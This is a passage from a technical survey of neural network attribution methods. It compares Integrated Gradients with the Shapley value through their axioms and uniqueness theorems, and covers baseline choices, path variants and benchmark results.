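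The better explanation depends on how someone will use it. Near the input, raising $x_1$ by 1% raises the output by about 170%, while raising $x_2$ by 1% raises it by 1%. Someone choosing which input to adjust should therefore look at $x_1$, and IG attributes more of the output to it. IG reflects the function's behavior near the input because about 64% of the output's rise occurs on the last hundredth of the straight line. But resetting either input to its baseline removes the whole output, so an explanation of which inputs were necessary should treat both equally.

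The ratio also depends on how $x_1$ is recorded. If the model's input were $z = x_1^{100}$ instead, the function would be $zx_2$ and IG too would split the change equally. ASI doesn't prevent this, because it covers only changes of unit and zero point, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, and not changes such as income to its logarithm.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn get from monomials to other functions by using Taylor approximations, which are sums of monomials that match a function more and more closely near the baseline. They require the credits for these approximations to converge to the credits for the function. The argument also needs linearity, which appears in their summary of the axioms but not in the theorem.

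The axiom is too strong for some networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the Taylor approximations of an analytic function converge everywhere between baseline and input, which is not always true. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which many networks use to turn a score into a probability, has a Taylor series around 0 that converges only for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. With baseline 0 and input 4, the approximations swing more and more widely, and so do IG's credits for them, so IG itself violates the axiom. Replacing the Taylor approximations with polynomials whose slopes converge everywhere between baseline and input would avoid the problem.

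Even with this repair, the theorem is a weak argument for IG. The monomial rule already assigns every monomial the credits that IG gives, and the other conditions only extend them to more complicated functions. Anyone who prefers an equal split of $x_1^{100}x_2$ will reject the rule. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity are more informative, because they imply IG's division without any condition on exponents.

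### Newer ways to choose a path

Some recent papers replace these axioms with other principles. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that large positive and negative credits can cancel in the total and mislead the reader. They propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Their theorem is that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic, which here means a shortest path if we measure length by how much the output rises and falls along the way. They conclude that a curved path adapted to the model is the only correct one.

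The theorem fails for the linear function $2x_1 - x_2$. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, every path gives credits of 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The straight line is still a geodesic, because the output rises at a constant rate along it. For $x_1x_2$, every monotone path satisfies the axiom, so the axiom does not single one out.

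The method may still be useful. On 100 photographs, Salek and Enguehard masked the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Their approximate geodesics scored 0.27 and IG scored 0.21, where higher is better. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per image, and IG took about a second.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* derives a straight line from a principle of least effort. Among all flows that turn a collection of random noise patterns into a collection of realistic images, it selects the one with the smallest average squared speed. Detours and changes of speed both increase this average, so in the ideal case the flow moves each noise pattern in a straight line at constant speed to the image matched with it. The resulting attribution is IG with a different baseline for each image.

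This justifies the straight line without symmetry or ASI. However, the squared speed sums the squared changes of all inputs, so changing the units can alter which noise pattern belongs to which image. The paper does not claim that its principle is best for every purpose.

They could only approximate the ideal flow with a trained network, but the resulting paths were nearly straight, on average 2.3% longer than a straight line for small photographs and 1.1% longer for portraits. When they replaced the learned path with a straight line between the same endpoints, they got similar results in tests on a subset of the small photographs.

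### Where the Shapley value drops out

Each of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterizations has to exclude the Shapley value, and the condition that excludes it is the one a critic of IG would question. All the examples use a zero baseline.

| Axioms that lead to IG | Why the Shapley value fails |
| --- | --- |
| Symmetry and ASI, for a single monotone path | It averages over several paths |
| Linearity, completeness, NDP, ASI, proportionality | For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,2)$ it gives 10 and 17 instead of 9 and 18 |
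| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | At $(1,1)$ it gives $x_2$ a credit of ½ for $x_1^2x_2$, but $x_1$ only ⅓ for $\tfrac13x_1^3$, although the slopes are equal |
| Linearity, the monomial rule, continuity of Taylor approximations | It splits $x_1^{100}x_2$ equally |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they cite Friedman and Moulin's result that no cost-sharing method has all the properties one might want. They do not present their own theorems as proof that everyone should use IG. In their view, the less common axioms indicate when IG is preferable, and they expect other properties to favour other methods elsewhere.

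## Which axioms lead to the Shapley value instead?

The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorems, whose axioms exclude IG. With $d$ inputs, it averages over $d!$ paths along the edges of the box between baseline and input, one path for each order of the inputs. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that these paths require no integration. Only one input changes along each edge, so its credit is the change in $f$ from one corner to the next.

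These paths are all monotone, so the Shapley value satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and NDP, as well as symmetry and ASI.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that IG is closely related to this average. One can divide each input's change into $m$ equal pieces, treat every piece as a separate input, and average over all orders of the pieces. When $m$ is large, a random order mixes the pieces evenly, so nearly all the paths stay close to the diagonal. For $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, the credit for $x_1$ is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{1}{6m}$. This is ½ for one piece, which is the Shapley value, and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches IG's ⅔ as the pieces shrink.

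### Nine axioms for whole functions

Christiansen's theorem for insurers requires a recorded history. His second theorem, in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (Christiansen, 2023), does not. It starts with a function $F$ of $d$ real variables and a baseline of zero, and asks for credits $G_1(x), \dots, G_d(x)$ at every input $x$. He proposes nine axioms:

1. The credits sum to $F(x)$.
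2. Relabelling the inputs relabels the credits in the same way.
3. An input that $F$ ignores gets a constant credit.
4. The credits for a sum of two functions are the sums of their credits.
5. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its credits by that constant.
6. If $F$ ignores an input, the value of that input affects nobody's credit.
7. If a sequence of functions converges to $F$ at every point, their credits converge to the credits for $F$.
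8. If $F$ is continuous, so are the credits.
9. Rescaling an input doesn't change the credits, as long as the rescaling is continuous and invertible and leaves zero in place.

The credits sum to $F(x)$ rather than $F(x) - F(0)$, so they must also account for $F(0)$. The axioms require $F(0)$ to be split equally among the inputs and the rest to be divided according to the baseline Shapley value. The theorem covers all Borel measurable functions, which include practically every function that occurs in applications, even those with jumps.

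As written, axiom 8 applies to each point separately, and the Shapley value can violate it if $F$ has a jump elsewhere. Christiansen's proof needs the axiom only for functions that are continuous everywhere.

His proof starts with products. For $F = x_1x_2$, rescaling the inputs by $a$ and $b$ multiplies the function by $ab$, so by axioms 5 and 9 the credits at $(a,b)$ are $ab$ times the credits at $(1,1)$. The two credits at $(1,1)$ are equal by axiom 2 and sum to 1, so each input gets half the product everywhere. By axiom 9, we can also replace a positive $x_1$ by its square, so $x_1^2x_2$ splits equally too. Sums of such terms give all polynomials, and limits give the remaining functions.

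A more direct argument shows which axioms matter most.

1. By linearity and axiom 7, each credit must be a weighted sum of the values of $F$ at finitely many points. If it used infinitely many, we could choose a function that grows so fast across them that the credit would not converge.
2. Some rescalings leave both 0 and $x_i$ where they are but move any other value we like. By axiom 9, the credits can't change, so they can use only points where each input is either 0 or at its final value. These are the corners of the box.
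3. On the corners, the remaining axioms reduce to those that Shapley used in 1953, and they determine his value.

Axiom 7 alone excludes IG. The function $\sin(n(x_1-x_2))/n$ never exceeds $1/n$ in absolute value, so it converges to zero as $n$ grows. But its slopes on the diagonal are 1 and −1 for every $n$, so IG's credits at $(1,1)$ are also 1 and −1. The Shapley credits are $\sin(n)/n$ and $-\sin(n)/n$, which converge to zero.

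However, axiom 7 doesn't single out the Shapley value. Averaged sequential updating in two steps satisfies the first eight axioms because it uses only finitely many points, but it gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.625 for $x_1^2x_2$. Axiom 9 excludes this method because a rescaling can move the halfway point.

### What rescaling does to a straight line

Unlike ASI, axiom 9 covers curved scales, such as recording the area of a square instead of the length of its side. Suppose the model for $x_1^2x_2$ receives $z$, the cube root of $x_1$, instead of $x_1$ and cubes it internally. The function becomes $z^6x_2$. Both inputs still go from 0 to 1 and the model gives the same output in every situation, but IG's credits change from ⅔ and ⅓ to 6/7 and 1/7.

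| What we record instead of $x_1$ | Function | IG | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ itself | $x_1^2x_2$ | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Its cube root | $z^6x_2$ | 6/7, 1/7 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Its square | $z\,x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Its fourth power | $z^{1/2}x_2$ | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A suitable choice of scale can bring IG's split arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 or to 1 and 0. The Shapley value stays the same because it depends only on the function's values at the four corners, which these rescalings don't change.

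Economists knew about this problem before anyone applied IG to networks. In *Ordinal cost sharing*, Sprumont (1998) characterized the Shapley method of cost sharing using a condition he named ordinality, which requires cost shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing changes of scale. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) repeats one of his examples, in which two places share a travel cost of $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their distances from the destination. When both distances are 1, the IG formula gives them cost shares of 5/3 and 4/3. If $t_2$ instead represents the second place's travel time, which is the square root of its distance, the cost becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$ and each place pays 3/2.

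An insurer with a recorded path doesn't have this problem. Whether it quotes an exchange rate in dollars per euro or euros per dollar, the line integral is the same by the chain rule, because the recorded path changes shape along with the scale. IG depends on the scale because it uses a straight line instead, and a line that is straight on one scale is usually curved on another.

### Do pixels, embeddings and activations have a natural scale?

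For pixels, there is a good case that they don't. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, where a value of one half represents about a fifth of full light. If we converted a photograph to physical light levels and put the reverse conversion in front of the network, the picture, the black baseline and the network's output would stay the same, but IG's attributions would generally change. Someone who wants to know which parts of a scene mattered shouldn't get a different answer because of the file format.

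But an explanation can also be about how the network used its numbers. Its first layer adds up the stored pixel values with fixed weights, and training adjusted those weights for that scale. The same is true of activations, the outputs of units inside the network. We can double the output of a ReLU unit and halve the weights applied to it without affecting anything else, so its unit is arbitrary, which ASI already covers. If we cubed the output, the next layer would have to undo the cube before using it in a weighted sum. For this purpose, the straight line has a natural meaning and axiom 9 is too strong.

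An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. The individual numbers often have no meaning of their own, and we can replace them with sums and differences of each other if we adjust the next layer to match. Axiom 9 doesn't cover this replacement because it only concerns rescaling each input separately.

For example, suppose a word has two embedding coordinates, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the model computes $u_1u_2w$, where $w$ is another input. All three go from 0 to 1. IG and the Shapley value both give each of them ⅓, so the word gets ⅔. If we instead describe the word by $a = (u_1+u_2)/2$ and $b = (u_1-u_2)/2$, the function becomes $(a^2-b^2)w$, where $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and $b$ starts and ends at 0. IG still gives the word ⅔, but the Shapley value now gives it ½.

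IG's total for a word doesn't change when we mix its coordinates this way, because a linear change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight. The Shapley value shares this property only if we treat the whole word as a single input and replace all its coordinates at once. It then gives the word ½ in both descriptions.

Some quantities clearly have a natural scale. Christiansen applies his theorem to housemates who share an electricity bill that depends on their total consumption. Suppose the bill is 10 euros times the square root of the total, and they use 1 and 3 units. The Shapley value charges them 6.34 and 13.66 euros. Most people would probably prefer 5 and 15, which is the same price per unit. Because units of electricity add up to a meaningful total, there is no reason to require the shares to stay the same under a nonlinear rescaling of one housemate's meter.

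### Should a larger input ever get less credit?

Sundararajan and Najmi show that, under some technical conditions, the baseline Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, ASI, symmetry and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if $f$ never falls when $x_i$ rises, then raising the final value of $x_i$, with everything else fixed, must not lower its credit. Replacing this axiom with proportionality leads to IG.

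Their proof uses ASI to move the baseline to zero and then adds a steep linear function, as in the proof of the NDP theorem, so that a cost-sharing theorem applies.

IG can violate demand monotonicity badly. Let $f$ be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a zero baseline and $x_2 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0.9$, then $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight-line path, so it gets all the credit, 0.9. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, then $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the path, so the credit for $x_1$ drops to 0 even though the output has risen to 1. Under the Shapley value, the credit for each input rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

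Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function at $(5,1)$. They find it reasonable that IG gives all the credit to $x_2$, the input that limits the output. This makes sense for an engineer looking for a bottleneck, but it would confuse someone comparing two loan applicants when the one with the higher income gets less credit for income. They give the Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, but the correct values are ½ and ½, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have moved.

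*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995; journal version 1999) studies cost-sharing methods that satisfy linearity and dummy. It considers four further axioms: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality, and an upper bound on each share when the goods are interchangeable. Methods that satisfy linearity and dummy can satisfy only three of the six possible pairs of these axioms, and each of the three pairs characterizes a method or family of methods.

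| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Proportionality | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages over orders, including Shapley | yes | yes | no | no |
| Aumann-Shapley (IG) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Serial cost sharing | no | yes | no | yes |

Serial cost sharing raises all inputs at the same speed until each reaches its final value. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,\tfrac12)$, it credits $x_1$ with ⅜ and $x_2$ with ⅛, whereas the other two methods in their symmetric form credit each with ¼. Its results depend on the inputs' units, so it is a poor choice when the inputs are age and cholesterol.

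Wang and Zhu avoid part of the conflict by giving up linearity. No linear method that satisfies dummy can satisfy both ordinality and proportionality, but their method does. It rescales the inputs so that each contributes at the same constant rate per unit along the straight line, then divides the cost in proportion to the rescaled amounts. In the travel example, each place pays 3/2 whether we record distance or time. The method works only when suitable scales exist. Because the scales depend on the cost function, an input's share of two costs added together can differ from the sum of its shares of each.

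These results concern the baseline version of the Shapley value. Some explanation tools use another version, which replaces a missing input with an average over training examples that match the known inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can violate the dummy axiom. In their diabetes example, a linear model did not depend on seven of its ten inputs, but those inputs still received credit because of correlations in the data.

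### When the two methods agree

With two inputs, IG and the Shapley value differ only in how they divide the joint effect. IG gives $x_1$ the part from the triangle below the diagonal and $x_2$ the part from the triangle above, while the Shapley value gives each input half of the joint effect. The two methods therefore agree when the triangles contribute equally.

For $x_1^2x_2$ the mixed derivative is $2x_1$. Its integral is ⅔ over the lower triangle and ⅓ over the upper one, which are IG's credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$. IG and the Shapley value agree only if the integrals over the two triangles are equal. For this to hold for every baseline and input, the mixed derivative must be constant, so $f$ has the form $g(x_1) + h(x_2) + c\,x_1x_2$.

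Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and input exactly when $f$ is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no input is raised to a power above 1, such as $x_1x_2x_3 + 4x_1x_3$. On this class of functions, only one method satisfies linearity, dummy, ASI, equal treatment under relabelling, and the condition that no input gets negative credit for increasing the output.

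Many financial formulas belong to this class, including the value of a foreign stock in home currency and the expenditure of the firm that buys abroad. In the earlier example, both methods attribute 8.6 of the rise of 86 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. For a product of $n$ inputs, Sun and Sundararajan also give an algorithm that takes about $n^2$ steps per credit instead of visiting all $2^n$ corners.

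Neural networks rarely have this form. Ward and colleagues independently proved that the methods agree on additive functions plus products of two inputs, and expect them to diverge when a model has more complicated interactions.

### The Shapley value as a diagonal integral

Every function has a multilinear counterpart with the same corners, however. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their final values and the others have their baseline values. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined the multilinear extension

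$$F(p_1,\dots,p_d) = \sum_S \Bigl(\prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1-p_i)\Bigr) v(S)$$

where each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1. If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, then $F$ equals the output of the original function at that corner. The Shapley value uses only the corners, so it is the same for $F$ as for $f$. But $F$ is multilinear, so its Shapley value equals its IG attribution from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. This gives Owen's formula:

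$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

The formula also has a probabilistic explanation. Suppose each input switches from its baseline value to its final value at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders are then equally likely. If input $i$ switches at time $t$, each other input has already switched with probability $t$. The derivative $\partial F/\partial p_i$ at $(t,\dots,t)$ is the average change in output when input $i$ switches at time $t$. Averaging this over all $t$ gives the input's Shapley value.

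In the running example, only the corner $(1,1)$ has a nonzero output, so $F = p_1p_2$. The slope of $F$ in $p_1$ along the diagonal is $t$, which integrates to ½. IG instead integrates the slope of $x_1^2x_2$ itself, which gives ⅔.

An exact calculation from Owen's formula still takes $2^d$ outputs, but a computer can sample instead. It picks a time $t$, switches on each of the other inputs with probability $t$, and records the effect of switching input $i$. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) reduce the computation further by favouring very small and very large sets of inputs, although the result is no longer exactly the Shapley value. They also note that using only $t = \tfrac12$ gives a different measure, the Banzhaf value. This measure loses completeness. For $x_1x_2x_3$ on the unit cube, it gives each input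 ¼, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

So IG and the Shapley value are both integrals along a diagonal, and the dispute is about which function to integrate between the endpoints. For a photograph with a black baseline, IG at the halfway point uses the network's response to the picture at half brightness. Owen's formula uses the average response to pictures in which each pixel is either black or at its original brightness, depending on a coin toss.

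Sundararajan and Najmi consider such mixtures less realistic than dimmed pictures. Ward and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a classifier on 600 points close to a diagonal line, so that its two inputs were strongly correlated. For points on that line, the Shapley value and a version of IG for decision trees gave the two inputs nearly equal credit. After they retrained the classifier with 200 extra points scattered across the whole square, the Shapley value gave the first input up to six times as much credit as the second, while the IG credits changed much less.

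Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is usually safer, because edge paths pass through regions where the model had little data. But the extra points in their experiment came from the true rule, which treats the two inputs differently away from the line. The Shapley value reflected that difference, so the test shows that the method is sensitive to those regions, not that it is wrong there. Ward and colleagues recommend the Shapley value when a partial change makes no sense, such as adding half a player to a sports team.

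## Where do the baseline and the path come from when none is observed?

A photograph or a prompt has no earlier version, unlike a balance sheet, so neural network researchers have to choose both the baseline and the path. Either choice can change an attribution completely.

### How much depends on the baseline

Sarpong and Commey show this with $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, IG gives each input ½. From $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ moves, so it gets all the credit. For a general baseline $(a,b)$ the credits are

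$$A_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{(1+a)(1-b)}{2}$$

| Baseline | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Change in $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function and the input are the same in every row. Sarpong and Commey regard each result as valid for its own baseline, because each explains a different comparison. If a bank has to explain why it approved one applicant and rejected another, the approved applicant is a natural baseline. It is much less clear what to compare a photograph with when someone asks why a network labelled it "blackbird".

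Many researchers use a black image as the baseline. IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so every black pixel gets exactly zero, even if it is part of the object being classified. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of black pixels that belong to a bird. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found the same problem with the black parts of a killer whale. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the patient's high risk.

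Switching to another standard method doesn't help. Every method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP averages over monotone paths, and a pixel that starts and ends black stays black along all of them. These methods, including the baseline Shapley value, therefore give the pixel zero credit. That is correct for a comparison with a black picture, because the pixel has not changed. To credit the bird's black feathers, a researcher has to choose another baseline or give up one of the axioms.

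### Substitutes for black

Every substitute involves an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing.

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Which pixels get too little credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | No light | Black pixels |
| Mean | Its average over the training images | Pixels close to their average |
| Blurred copy | An average of its surroundings | Pixels that resemble their neighbours |
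| Uniform noise | A random colour | Pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Gaussian noise | Its own colour plus a random error | Pixels with a small random error |
| Maximum distance | The most different colour available | No pixel is ignored, but the baseline reveals much of the original image |

Sturmfels and colleagues tested several of these on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by credit, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Averaging over many noise images or training images did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

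That exception points to a problem with such tests, which need a baseline too because removing a pixel means replacing it with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking depended heavily on how the test replaced the pixels. A linear model with weights $w_i$ shows why. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, while adding noise to it changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise. The first test favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and the second favours methods that use the gradient alone.

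Picard and colleagues also studied the reverse test, called insertion, which starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. The rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images far from those the network was trained on.

### Averaging over training examples

Instead of choosing one baseline, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average IG over baselines from the training data. They call this method expected gradients:

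$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(X_i' - x_i)\,(-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(X' + t(x - X')\bigr)\right]$$

Here $X'$ is a random training example and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A computer draws many pairs of $X'$ and $t$, calculates a gradient for each, and averages the results. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this average converges more slowly than IG with a single baseline, because both the baseline and the position on the line are random.

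For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, suppose the training data contain the four corners of the unit square equally often. The credits from the four baselines average to ⅜ for each input. If the two inputs are always equal, so that the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, each input's average credit is ¼. The attribution depends on the training data as well as the function.

Averaging over training images as baselines usually gives a black pixel some credit, because most of those images are not black there. But in a linear model, the average credit is $w_i$ times the difference between the pixel and its mean, so a pixel that equals its mean gets zero, however large $w_i$ is. Averaging over one black and one white baseline, as a TensorFlow tutorial suggests, gives zero to mid-grey pixels in such a model.

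Lundstrom and colleagues worked out how the axioms change when the baseline is a distribution. Linearity, dummy and ASI carry over directly, but three others need new versions:

- **Completeness:** the credits sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X')$, the difference between the output and its average over the baselines.
- **Symmetry:** two interchangeable inputs with equal final values must get equal credit if swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. They no longer need equal values in each baseline.
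- **NDP:** no credit may be negative if $f$ never falls on the way from any of the baselines to the input.

The new NDP condition rarely applies. When some training images are brighter than the input at a pixel and others are darker, it requires that $f$ not fall as the pixel approaches its final value from either side. The final value must then give at least as high a score as any other value on the way.

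Averaged IG and the baseline Shapley value averaged over the same examples both satisfy all these versions, so the choice between them remains open. The researcher also has to choose the examples. A doctor who averages over healthy patients gets a different explanation from one who averages over everyone in the hospital.

### Baselines that are neutral for the model

A baseline could also be an input for which the model does not favour any output. Black images often don't meet this condition. When Picard and colleagues gave their network images made entirely of a standard replacement, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. They therefore optimised an image to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This image removed information while staying closer to familiar images than the standard replacements did. They designed it for deletion and insertion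 tests, but ablation inside a network also requires choosing reference values.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define neutrality through the network's output. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, their reference is a prediction of 0.1% for each. The method works backwards from the photograph:

1. Calculate the shortest route from the current class probabilities to the uniform ones. The square roots of the probabilities are a point on a sphere, and the route is an arc of a great circle.
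2. Divide the route into small steps, and at each step change the image so that the network's prediction moves to the next point.
3. Add up the gradients times the pixel changes along these images, and reverse the sign so that the path ends at the photograph.

The last image serves as the baseline, so each photograph has its own baseline. In practice, the method may not reach an image with a uniform prediction, but the credits still sum approximately to the change in score between the baseline and the photograph.

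An image can also produce a neutral prediction without looking neutral. In one example, a simpler version of the method made the prediction much less certain while the picture looked almost unchanged. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore added terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, these terms raised the insertion score (higher is better) from 0.347 to 0.492. IG scored 0.415, so the method's advantage in this test depends entirely on an assumption about what images look like.

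### Changing the path

Even with a suitable baseline, the straight line can pass through strange inputs. A path from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies that are still recognisable, but the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Expected gradients may therefore make the baseline more realistic but the images in between less so. Some data has no straight line between inputs at all. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a path through a graph of nodes and links must follow the links, and there may be several shortest paths.

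*Guided Integrated Gradients* adapts the path to the model by first moving the pixels that currently affect the output least. This reduces the noise that large gradients at unimportant pixels can add to the attribution. For example, suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and the inputs move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The slopes at $(0,0)$ are 2 and 1, so $x_2$ moves first and is credited with 1. Then $x_1$ moves and is credited with 3, which includes the whole joint effect. IG would give 2.5 to $x_1$ and 1.5 to $x_2$.

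The path depends on $f$, so the method violates linearity. It also violates ASI. If we record $x_1$ in units one tenth as large, its value goes from 0 to 10 and its initial slope is only 0.2, so $x_1$ now moves first and the credits become 2 and 2.

Manifold IG, which Zaher and colleagues proposed in 2024, adapts the path to the data. It assumes that realistic images lie on a data manifold, a small, curved part of the space of all possible images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, learns an approximation of this manifold. The method finds a curve between the baseline's code and the input's code along which the reconstructed image changes least in total. It then integrates the classifier's gradient along the reconstructed images.

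This path does not depend on the classifier, so the method keeps linearity. Once someone has chosen the path, the method works much like an insurer's attribution along a recorded history. But pixels may brighten and darken again, so the method loses NDP, and two pixels with the same start and end values may move differently, so it also loses symmetry. The choice of units can change the curve too. The credits add up to the difference in score between the reconstructed endpoints, so completeness holds for the original photograph only if its reconstruction gets the same score. According to Salek and Enguehard, the original procedure also requires researchers to retrain the classifier on reconstructed images.

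Salek and Enguehard's own method, Geodesic IG, adapts the path to the model instead. If there are only a few inputs, it connects each sampled point to its nearest neighbours, treats links with steep gradients as long, and finds the shortest route. The method also loses linearity, and the route need not be monotone.

A non-monotone path can give credit to a black pixel even when the baseline is black, by brightening the pixel and then darkening it again. Salek and Enguehard's method highlights the black jets in a photograph where IG does not. But their printed formula for paths made of short segments multiplies each pixel's gradients by its overall change from baseline to input. That change is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel would get no credit. The formula has to multiply the gradient on each segment by the pixel's change on that segment.

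### Do the new paths work better?

Martino and Tschiatschek tested these methods on six classifiers with a benchmark of 1,001 photographs. Their insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image in order of credit and measures how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer recovers. The deletion test blurs pixels in the same order, so a low score is better. The table gives the results for a small and a large classifier. Blur IG, the last method, follows a path along which a blurred copy gradually sharpens.

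| Method | ResNet-18: insertion | ResNet-18: deletion | ResNet-152: insertion | ResNet-152: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.587 | 0.324 |
| Expected gradients | 0.398 | 0.165 | 0.596 | 0.296 |
| Guided IG | 0.448 | 0.147 | 0.631 | 0.275 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.430 | 0.135 | 0.651 | 0.229 |
| Manifold IG | 0.405 | 0.197 | 0.609 | 0.333 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.265 |
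| Blur IG | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.704 | 0.206 |

Blur IG leads in every column, but the test also uses blurring, which Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge may favour it. FRInGe had a different advantage, because they tuned its settings on insertion and deletion scores for some of the same photographs. On ResNet-18, FRInGe took 55 seconds per image, while IG with 300 steps took 3 seconds.

Making the path follow the data manifold brought no clear benefit. This result is weak evidence against the idea, because the version tested used only 12 points on each path and averaged gradients of the predicted probability instead of integrating gradients of the score.

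Guided IG beat IG here, but not in Salek and Enguehard's tests. In their masking test on 100 photographs, Guided IG scored 0.20, slightly below IG's 0.21. Their other test was an artificial task with two inputs and two crescent-shaped classes. The network's output was nearly constant except near the boundary between the crescents, so points in the same class should have similar total credit. On a measure where chance is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.6, Geodesic IG scored 0.53, IG 0.49 and Guided IG 0.36.

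Another result in Martino and Tschiatschek's benchmark is harder to reconcile with the theory behind Geodesic IG. They added slight random noise to each image and used the attributions to predict the change in score. On ResNet-18, the mean squared error was 0.104 for IG and 3,810 for Geodesic IG. With noise this slight, an error of 3,810 means that the absolute values of the credits sum to thousands, although the score changes by a few dozen at most. Large positive and negative credits therefore cancelled in this implementation, which Salek and Enguehard designed the method to prevent.

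### The training run as an observed path

In one case, a network does have a recorded history. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the training data. Janice Lan and colleagues used this history in *LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* (2019). Their function is the loss $L$, their inputs are the network's parameters $\theta_i$, and the path is the actual course of training. Parameter $i$ gets

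$$A_i = \sum_k (\theta_{k+1,i} - \theta_{k,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\bigl(\theta_k + t(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $\theta_k$ is the list of all parameters after step $k$. A negative credit means that the parameter helped to reduce the loss. Lan and colleagues approximate each integral with gradients at the beginning, middle and end of the step, weighted 1, 4 and 1. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, but the attribution needs gradients over the whole training set, which makes it expensive.

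They found that barely more than half of the parameters reduced the loss in any given step. Some entire layers increased the loss over the whole of training, but the other layers reduced it by more. Improvements often peaked at the same step in several layers.

Christiansen's theorem applies here only if we assume something about what happens within a step. In the record, all parameters jump at once, and simultaneous jumps violate stability. Loss Change Allocation replaces each jump with a straight line, much as an insurer interpolates between two life tables. If we treat these lines as the true path and the loss is smooth, the formula above is the only one that satisfies additivity, normalization and stability.

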